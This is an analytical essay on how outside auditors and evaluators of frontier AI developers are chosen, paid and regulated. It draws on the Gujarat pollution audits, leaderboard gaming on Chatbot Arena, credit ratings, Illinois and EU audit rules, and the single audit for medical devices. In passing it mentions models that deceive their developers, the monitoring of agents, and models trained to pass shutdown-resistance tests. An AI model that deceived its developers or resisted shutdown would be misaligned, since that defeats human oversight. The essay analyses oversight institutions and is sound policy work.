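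AI developers also change much faster than hospitals. The Flemish hospitals had accreditation audits every three or four years, whereas developers release new models every few months. Developers' staff have less time to turn an assessor's demands into useful habits, and may prepare in bursts before a release. On the other hand, an AI test may become outdated before staff start to meet its requirements without thinking about them.

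Doctors and nurses belong to professions with their own training and standards, which they keep when they change employers. AI safety researchers have no comparable licence or established code. The petition signed by nearly 1,400 employees suggests that many of them care about safety, but their motivation may depend more on what their company rewards than a doctor's or nurse's does. They rarely see the harm they have prevented, so outside feedback could be more valuable to them than to a nurse who sees patients recover.

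Competition could hide crowding out or make it worse. Frey and Jegen expect little visible crowding out among competing firms, because successful ones learn to make outside incentives feel supportive. But they add that crowding out may help explain why other firms fail. AI developers also compete to release models quickly, which can make any request from an assessor feel like an obstacle. If every developer eventually passes the same assessment, some may leave it for the same reason Flemish hospitals may have left accreditation.

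### A comparable study inside an AI company

Researchers could begin as Zegers and colleagues did, by listing every outside request over several months. For each, they could record who asked, who did the work, how long it took, and whether another assessor had asked for something similar in a different form. They could also ask staff which requests were useful, unnecessary or unreasonable, and measure motivation and autonomy on the same scales.

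A single survey would probably have too few respondents. Researchers would need about 460 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13, and few safety teams are likely to be that large. Surveying the same people before and after a new assessor arrives would give more information from a smaller group. An outside team would have to keep the answers anonymous, because staff who fear for their jobs may not admit that they have stopped caring.

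The study should also measure what staff do, such as how many safety tests they start without an outside request, what share of those they finish, and how quickly the company fixes flaws found by its own staff compared with flaws found by an assessor. It could compare teams that deal with the new assessor to teams that don't.

If staff start fewer tests of their own after the assessor arrives, they may have less time, as multitasking theory predicts, or they may have lost interest (crowding out). The hours they spend on the assessor and their behaviour after the assessment ends would help to separate the two explanations. Staff who only lacked time should return to their own tests once they have it again, so if they don't, crowding out is more likely.

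## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, and who chooses and pays the assessor

The hospital studies couldn't show whether outside assessment caused better or worse care. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested cause and effect by choosing at random which factories would have a new kind of pollution audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the new audits were far more honest and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

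### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing an inaccurate report, and plants that submitted no report could lose their water and electricity.

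But the prices suggest that auditors often skipped the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. An auditor who had already agreed to report low pollution had no reason to spend money on samples. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and gave most of them only a token review.

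### What the experiment changed

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. **Choice.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
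3. **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The colleges were in effect a second assessor. They measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, but the plants had not chosen them. Near the end of the second year, they also took readings at some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the two groups:

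| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. When auditors invented readings under the old system, they usually put them just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. A reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

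Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest or more skilled auditors joining the scheme.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

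The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limit, probably because plants slightly over it faced little risk of a severe penalty even when audited honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

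The Gujarat plants were responding to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. The Belfer Center's review found that governments almost never take binding action on adverse findings, which limits what honest assessment could achieve for AI. Better reports might still influence customers and the press.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

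The best evidence on a single part of the new system concerns auditors' pay for accuracy. When this pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain part of the jump.

The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more honest, but not that pooled payment alone would do so. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that plants or auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people doing the rechecks.

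### The arithmetic of assessor shopping

Gujarat's plants could look for an auditor willing to lie. Assessor shopping also misleads readers even when every assessor is honest, because assessors make random errors and the customer can pick the most favorable result.

Suppose that each assessor's score equals the true score plus an independent error, which follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer hires two assessors and publishes only the higher score. The higher of two errors, $X$ and $Y$, is their average plus half the distance between them, so its expected value is

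$$E[\max(X,Y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-Y| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

The last column of this table considers a developer whose true score is 1 point below the pass mark:

| Assessors hired | Expected inflation of the best score | Chance that at least one score passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

A developer that should fail will probably pass if it can hire five assessors and hide any failing scores. Averaging all five scores would give an unbiased result with less than half the error of a single score.

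Assessors often make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation from picking the best of several scores. If their errors have a correlation of $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of five scores is inflated by 0.82 instead of 1.16. But shared errors aren't a remedy, because averaging the scores doesn't remove them.

A developer that reports only the best of five scores misleads readers by not mentioning the other four. Readers could correct for the selection if they knew about it and knew roughly how large the errors were.

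### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also do this with a single assessor by submitting many versions of a model. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately and choose which one to release. It counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

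To test the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The published margins of error imply that each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. But a developer that submitted 27 identical copies under those conditions and kept the best score could expect to gain about 22 points.

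In practice, private versions usually differ. In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and releasing the better version is a proper use of testing. But the best score still tends to be partly luck, and finding out how much requires new votes.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the combined effect: in one passage, testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points in a simulation, while in another, testing 10 versions raises it by about 100. Most of its authors also worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the result. That interest doesn't account for what the test with identical copies found.

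Private testing also benefits developers by bringing in more prompts from Arena's users with each extra version. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%. The win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Developers can therefore use private testing to tune their models to one assessor's audience.

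### The operator's reply

The operator disputed the criticism. It said it published a score only for the version a developer released, and had designed this policy to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. According to The Decoder, it also denied that submitting more versions automatically gives a developer an advantage. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the operator's explanation of its policy missed the point, because developers could still test dozens of models, release the one with the best score and leave no trace of the rest.

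Arena's best argument was that new votes soon correct a lucky score. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. This helps, but how much depends on how the old votes are counted. If a model had 2,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, and all count equally, half the original luck remains in the score. Using only the new votes would remove all of it.

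The operator has since tightened some rules. Under a policy it updated in September 2025, when it was called LMArena, the leaderboard is limited to generally available models, and the operator promises to keep a public log of changes to the method. Under its April 2026 rules, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score.

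These rules make it harder for a developer to have one model ranked and release another. Readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried, which they would need to know to correct for luck. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit ratings suggest that using competition to curb one assessor's excessive influence can backfire when the assessed companies choose their assessors. A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and companies that borrow usually pay for their own ratings.

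Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the credit rating business until a third, Fitch, gained a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. We would expect this if the older agencies had become more lenient to keep their customers.

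The timing doesn't prove that Fitch caused the rise in ratings, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, with controls for this kind of problem. They compared the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies protect their reputations. Economists have not settled which is right.

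The effect of competition may also depend on which competitor is gaining ground. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to enter the market. Stronger regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

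Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence about payment. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### The case for a regulated market

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that competition between private assessors can work if governments set the goal. In the market they propose, governments license private regulators and decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve. The regulators develop ways to achieve those outcomes and compete for customers. Each AI company must buy the services of one regulator.

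They argue that governments write rules slowly and can't match what companies spend on AI, whereas a profitable market could attract skilled people to invent better tests. The proposal differs from self-regulation because the government defines success and can act against a private regulator that does poor work.

The obvious objection to Clark and Hadfield's proposal is that AI companies would still choose and pay their regulators. They recognise the risk of capture and collusion, and cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the limits of such arrangements. Whether the proposal avoids the same failure depends mostly on whether the government can detect a lenient regulator.

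The Gujarat case shows that the power to punish auditors isn't enough to prevent false reports. The state certified its auditors and could remove their certification, much as a government would license private regulators in Clark and Hadfield's market. The old system still produced many false reports because nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements. But nobody in that market rewarded better methods either, so its failure doesn't show that a well-supervised market would fail.

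### How should a government reward private regulators?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use game theory to study what kind of government payment would make such a market work. In their model, a private regulator either invests in good tests or uses cheap ones that detect nothing. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop safely.

Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches does not give it a lasting reason to use good tests, because it earns nothing once those tests have made companies behave safely. Suppose that good tests cost the regulator 1, cheap tests cost it nothing, and companies behave safely when they face good tests. A regulator that uses good tests then catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1. It switches to cheap tests, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

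The alternative is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The government always pays the regulator, except when it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Let the payment be $g$, and let $f$ be the chance that the government discovers a miss. In a simplified version of the model, a regulator with good tests and safe companies earns $g-1$, while one with cheap tests and unsafe companies earns $g(1-f)$. Good tests are the better choice when

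$$g-1 > g(1-f), \quad\text{or}\quad gf > 1$$

If the government discovers one miss in five, the payment must be more than five times the extra cost of good tests. It could be smaller if the regulator lost several payments for each miss discovered. Gujarat's pay for accuracy worked somewhat like this, because the rechecked readings determined an auditor's fee for every audit. It rewarded accurate readings rather than discoveries of pollution, so auditors had no reason to exaggerate pollution.

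Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulated market can balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. But their model leaves out much of the problem with Gujarat's old system, because it matches each company with a regulator, so companies can't shop around for a lenient one. It also relies on a government that can discover what private regulators miss, although a shortage of government expertise is one of the main reasons to want such a market.

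*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a different arrangement, in which one evaluator earns fees from developers. Developers can pay to submit a model several times and keep the best score, and can buy early access to new benchmarks. In two runs with language models playing the developers, funders and regulator, the gap between benchmark scores and what users got widened slightly. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose on average in 30 runs where decisions followed fixed rules. Either change in concentration could be due to chance.

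These results come from a simulation, which its designers use to generate hypotheses, not to predict real markets. It has no competing evaluators, so it can't show whether competition would make the problem better or worse. Their formula also overestimates the inflation from repeated submissions when there are few of them. For the best of two, it gives 1.18 standard deviations, but the exact value is 0.56.

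### Who pays AI assessors in 2026

AI developers choose most of their outside assessors, as Gujarat's plants did, but they don't always pay them. METR relies on donations and took no payment for its report on the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is working at OpenAI without a fee. Taking no money from the developer removes an assessor's most obvious reason to soften its findings.

The developer still chooses the assessor, and METR still needs access to unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time, just as a Gujarat plant could under the old system. We can't tell from the experiment how much is gained by changing who pays while the assessed company still chooses.

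Donations can also influence an assessor. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings, while donors who have invested in AI companies may prefer reassuring ones. An assessor with many donors depends less on any one of them, but it may still grow more slowly than a company that charges for its work.

For-profit assessors can expand with demand, but they need repeat customers. Accenture is in a similar position to a Gujarat auditor, because Anthropic chose it and is also its business partner. A large firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor, which should make it more careful. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight, even in markets with only a few large firms.

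The AEF-1 standard has rules on pay that depends on results and on when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Such rules can prevent a developer from openly paying for a good result but, as Bak-Coleman objected, they can't remove an assessor's hope of being invited back.

Under proposals for pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the assessors from it. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but the researchers raised the money for that pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would accept a levy. Gujarat's industry had already gone to court to try to end the audit requirement.

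The independent body would also need to choose the assessors. If a developer could still pick its assessor and send the bill to the fund, lenient assessors would continue to get more work. Random assignment is harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. An AI assessor with a fixed term of several years could publish an unwelcome finding without losing its appointment, as long as the developer couldn't respond by cutting its access.

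## Overlapping legal duties to be audited, and the single audit for medical devices

Gujarat's courts required an audit but left each plant to choose and pay its auditor. The new AI laws mostly leave developers to choose and pay their assessors too. They differ much more in what the assessor must judge, and several don't require an assessment at all.

### What each law asks an assessor to judge

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models create, and a Code of Practice explains how they can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary, but that a developer that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act in some other way.

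The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

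Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year.

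The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers more than the framework. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the act mentions no right to test a model or interview staff. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

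Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would bar an auditor like Accenture that also promotes the developer's products. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. State officials also get the redacted report.

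California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state designates as expert in AI risk and that companies are explicitly free not to use. The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. They must also avoid conflicts of interest, though legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit.

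The first version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This was close to the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a later version in which a state commission would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the current version, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

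New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe in detail how they handle a list of safety matters, including the use of outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act omits the outside audit that earlier drafts included. A separate bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would add rules for verifiers who check whether a developer follows its own framework.

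| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Large frontier developers | Auditors | Large frontier developers |
| What the assessor judges | The model's risks | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | No audit required |
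| Access | Adequate for the evaluation, which can include model internals | Materials reasonably necessary | – | – |
| Who picks the assessor | Developer | Developer | Audited company, if it wants an audit | – |
| Who sees the findings | EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public and state officials, with redactions | Audited company | – |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2028 | 2028 (criteria) and 2029 (registry) | January 2027 |

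In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Congress has passed no comparable law. MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that federal legislation remained stalled, although California's governor and the major AI companies were asking for it.

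Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". "Harmonized" suits the rules on frameworks, since the lists of topics in the New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical, but only Illinois requires audits. The differences between states may grow, because Virginia approved its own law on verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 797* (2026).

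### One developer's year

Suppose that a developer called Alder is subject to all of these laws in 2029, and that none of them has changed. Alder has signed the EU Code and the White House accord. It releases a new model, Finch, in April and an improved version in October.

| When | What Alder does | Outside assessment needed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Renews its disclosure statement in Illinois and hires an audit firm | – |
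| February–March | Prepares Finch for release | Evaluation of Finch for the EU Code |
| April | Releases Finch, reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes its transparency reports | – |
| June–August | Gives the audit firm its records | Illinois audit |
| September | Publishes the audit summary and redacted report | – |
| October | Releases the improved Finch | A second EU evaluation, unless an exception applies |

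Alder must also send Illinois a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own use of its models, normally every three months.

Alder can use some of the same work to meet more than one requirement. The evaluation of Finch satisfies the EU Code, and Alder can describe it in its Illinois transparency report, which must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The evaluation also gives the audit firm evidence that Alder uses outside assessors, as it committed to do in its framework. The audit firm could examine Alder's internal controls once and use the results for both Illinois and the accord. If Alder also wanted an audit under California law, the firm could reuse most of its work but would have to register in California.

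The EU evaluation and the Illinois audit can't replace each other, because the evaluator tests what Finch can do while the auditor reads Alder's records to check whether managers followed the approval process. Alder therefore needs at least one of each, and probably a second evaluation in October.

Alder could hire one organisation for both jobs, but it would then be auditing a process that included its own tests. If it had missed a dangerous ability in March, it would have a reason not to criticise the testing in August. Hiring two assessors would cost more, and Alder's staff would have to explain the same systems twice.

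In October, Alder might invoke an EU exception by claiming that the improved Finch is similarly safe to the original and needs no new outside evaluation. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance, which can depend heavily on the scaffold. Even if the EU accepts the claim, Alder's own framework may promise an outside test for every new version. Skipping that test would then break the framework, which Illinois can punish.

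The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the law covers, the maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. A published finding that Alder had broken its own safety promises could easily cost it more in lost customers.

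### One framework, two readings

An audit of whether a company follows its own framework is only as demanding as the framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes three developers' promises about outside testing. Anthropic says evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with outsiders "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind also uses the phrase "as appropriate". An auditor could hardly find that a developer had broken any of these promises unless the developer had ignored outside assessors altogether.

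Vague wording also lets two competent auditors reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose Alder's framework says it will repeat its hacking tests after a "substantial change" to a model. In July, Alder gives Finch better tools and lets it work ten times as long on each task, without further training. Alder doesn't repeat the tests.

An auditor who equates a model with its trained parameters would find no change and so no deviation. Another, who knows how much tools and longer running times can improve a model's results, would report a material deviation. Alder's engineers may have meant the first reading, while customers who read the framework probably assumed the second. The Illinois act helps by requiring a framework to explain when a modification is large enough to trigger new disclosures, but it leaves the wording to the developer.

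Differences between laws can also lead assessors to judge the same document differently. Illinois asks how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York asks for a detailed description of how it "handles" the topic. A page of general principles might satisfy an Illinois auditor but not a New York official. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those rules could make New York's expectations clearer, but also move them further from those of Illinois.

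Illinois punishes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, so a cautious legal department would prefer to make fewer precise promises. Developers can also change a framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. One remedy is for the state to set minimum standards for frameworks, as a bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) in May would do, though these standards might be vague too.

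### Why a developer can pass an audit while a test raises alarm

Suppose Alder's framework requires extra security if a model solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks in Alder's own tests. Finch solves 35%, so Alder releases it with ordinary security. In May, an outside evaluator uses a better scaffold, and Finch solves 60%.

The auditor can still report that Alder followed its framework, because Alder ran the promised test, compared the result with the promised threshold and acted on it. The evaluator can also be right that Finch is dangerous enough to need better security, because it judged the model rather than Alder's conduct before release. If both are right, the framework is at fault, because it relied on a test that underestimated what Finch could do.

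A low threshold for concern would not fix every such case. A framework may leave out a risk, for example when it covers hacking but not a model that deceives its developer. It may also set the threshold for extra security so high that a model below it can still do serious damage.

The findings would conflict if Alder had promised more in its framework. If it had committed to using the best available scaffold, the evaluator's 60% would be evidence that it had not done so, and the auditor would need to find out whether the better scaffold existed when Alder ran its test. Alder might also have made a materially false statement if it learned of the 60% in May and still told customers in June that Finch was below its threshold for concern. The Illinois audit covers such statements, although the act excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

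Conversely, even if every test of Finch was reassuring, Alder could fail its audit because it had not reviewed its framework that year or had left out required information. Model tests can also miss a more serious failure, since outsiders who test a model through an external interface can't tell whether the company's monitoring of its own agents works.

A press release that says "Alder passes independent safety audit" would be accurate, but many people would take it to mean that Finch is safe.

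### How five regulators share one audit

Medical device manufacturers had a similar problem, because regulators in several countries wanted to inspect the same factories. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States now run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which began as a pilot in 2014 and has been in full operation since 2017.

The manufacturer chooses and pays an auditing organisation from the regulators' approved list. The regulators check these organisations by visiting their offices and watching them audit, whereas Gujarat's old system had no such routine checks.

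Auditors follow a common model with set tasks for each part of the business, such as management, design, production, purchasing and the reporting of harmful events. Most of the requirements come from ISO 13485, an international standard for how device manufacturers manage quality. Auditors also apply the rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. After the first full audit, they return for a shorter one in each of the next two years and repeat the full audit in the third.

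The programme grades each fault by a fixed rule:

| Type of fault | First time | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect on the device, such as poor document control | 1 | 2 |
| Direct effect on the device, such as poor design control | 3 | 4 |

The grade rises by 1 if the manufacturer has no documented procedure for the matter, and by 1 if it has shipped a faulty device, up to a maximum of 5. A repeated fault in design control starts at 4 and becomes a 5 if the manufacturer also shipped a faulty device. The auditors must warn the regulators within five working days if they find one grade 5 or at least three grade 4s.

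With a shared grading scale, two auditors who find the same fault should give it the same grade. They could still disagree about whether a fault exists, or whether it is the same one as last year.

Each regulator uses the report to make its own decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept it in place of a routine inspection, but the FDA still inspects when it suspects a particular problem and decides for itself whether a new device may go on sale. Canada goes furthest by requiring an MDSAP certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. Japan and Brazil can use the report to avoid doing their own factory inspection, and Australia treats the report as evidence when assessing a manufacturer.

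MDSAP is therefore narrower than full mutual recognition, in which a regulator accepts another country's decision as its own. The five regulators share the evidence from an audit but can reach different verdicts.

### Does the single audit save work or improve quality?

The time a joint audit saves depends on how many countries a manufacturer sells in. Suppose, for illustration, that a separate audit for each country takes 4 days and a joint one takes 8. A manufacturer that sells in all five countries would then need 8 days instead of 20. The joint audit would take the same time as separate audits for a manufacturer that sells in two countries, and 4 days longer for one that sells only in Canada.

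When Canada made the programme compulsory in 2019, small manufacturers especially complained about the cost, and some considered leaving the Canadian market. The programme had already reduced the required audit time for small companies. A joint audit can also cost more because it happens every year, whereas some regulators would have visited less often.

There is much less evidence on quality. The pilot tested whether the regulators could rely on shared audits and had no comparison group to show whether devices became safer. Manufacturers' willingness to take part shows mainly that they expect to save time or need access to the Canadian market. As with hospital accreditation, better-managed companies may also be more likely to volunteer.

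The Medical Device Single Audit Program audits how a manufacturer works and leaves the approval of each device to national regulators. In AI, the closest equivalent is an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The programme offers no precedent for sharing a judgement that a particular model is safe, which many people would most like a single AI audit to provide.

### What AI would need for a single audit

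Device regulators could build their single audit on an agreed standard, ISO 13485, because it already existed and their national rules overlapped with it. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, but it doesn't set a threshold for how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Developers set those thresholds in their own frontier frameworks. A single auditor could check both Alder and a rival, but against different promises, so the results would not be comparable.

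**Accredited assessors.** California will begin to designate and register auditors, and Illinois requires them to have demonstrated competence. Neither state has yet established that two auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It also proposes four levels of assurance, because an audit that relies on the company's statements gives less confidence than one that checks them. It describes the top two levels as impossible for now. Without such labels, Europe and Illinois might accept very different amounts of scrutiny as an "audit".

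Investigations can also be expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. An accredited auditor might need similar resources, and whoever runs the accreditation scheme would have to decide whether the audited company could supply them.

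A factory's quality system changes slowly enough for a yearly audit, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends reviewing slow-changing things, such as governance, yearly or at other regular intervals, monitoring the rest automatically, and conducting new reviews after major releases or incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. A shared annual audit's findings on Alder's governance could therefore stay useful for most of the year, while its findings on Finch might be out of date by October.

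Some laws already allow a modest form of recognition. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements if they satisfy its own. Illinois lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal regime once the state has designated it. To qualify, the regime must require independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risk and report incidents, and Congress has not created such a regime. The provision covers only federal rules, so Alder cannot use it to submit its EU evaluation in place of the Illinois audit.

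### Objections to harmonising early

The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author. It argued that AI auditing is still developing, and that a state that designates auditors now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which ones work. It also objected that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors and did not require independent checks of their methods, so California would give weak auditors official credibility.

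The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding audits, but the argument about methods is sound. As in the government institutes' joint tests, a shared mistake could go unnoticed. If Alder's auditor misreads the monitoring records, Illinois, California and the EU would all receive the same error.

Regulators who agree early may also set the standard too low, because they may only be able to agree on requirements that every developer already meets. Developers would then have little reason to exceed them. Once companies have built their reporting around a standard, changing it becomes expensive. A test of how models resist shutdown, for instance, could remain compulsory long after developers had trained their models to pass it.

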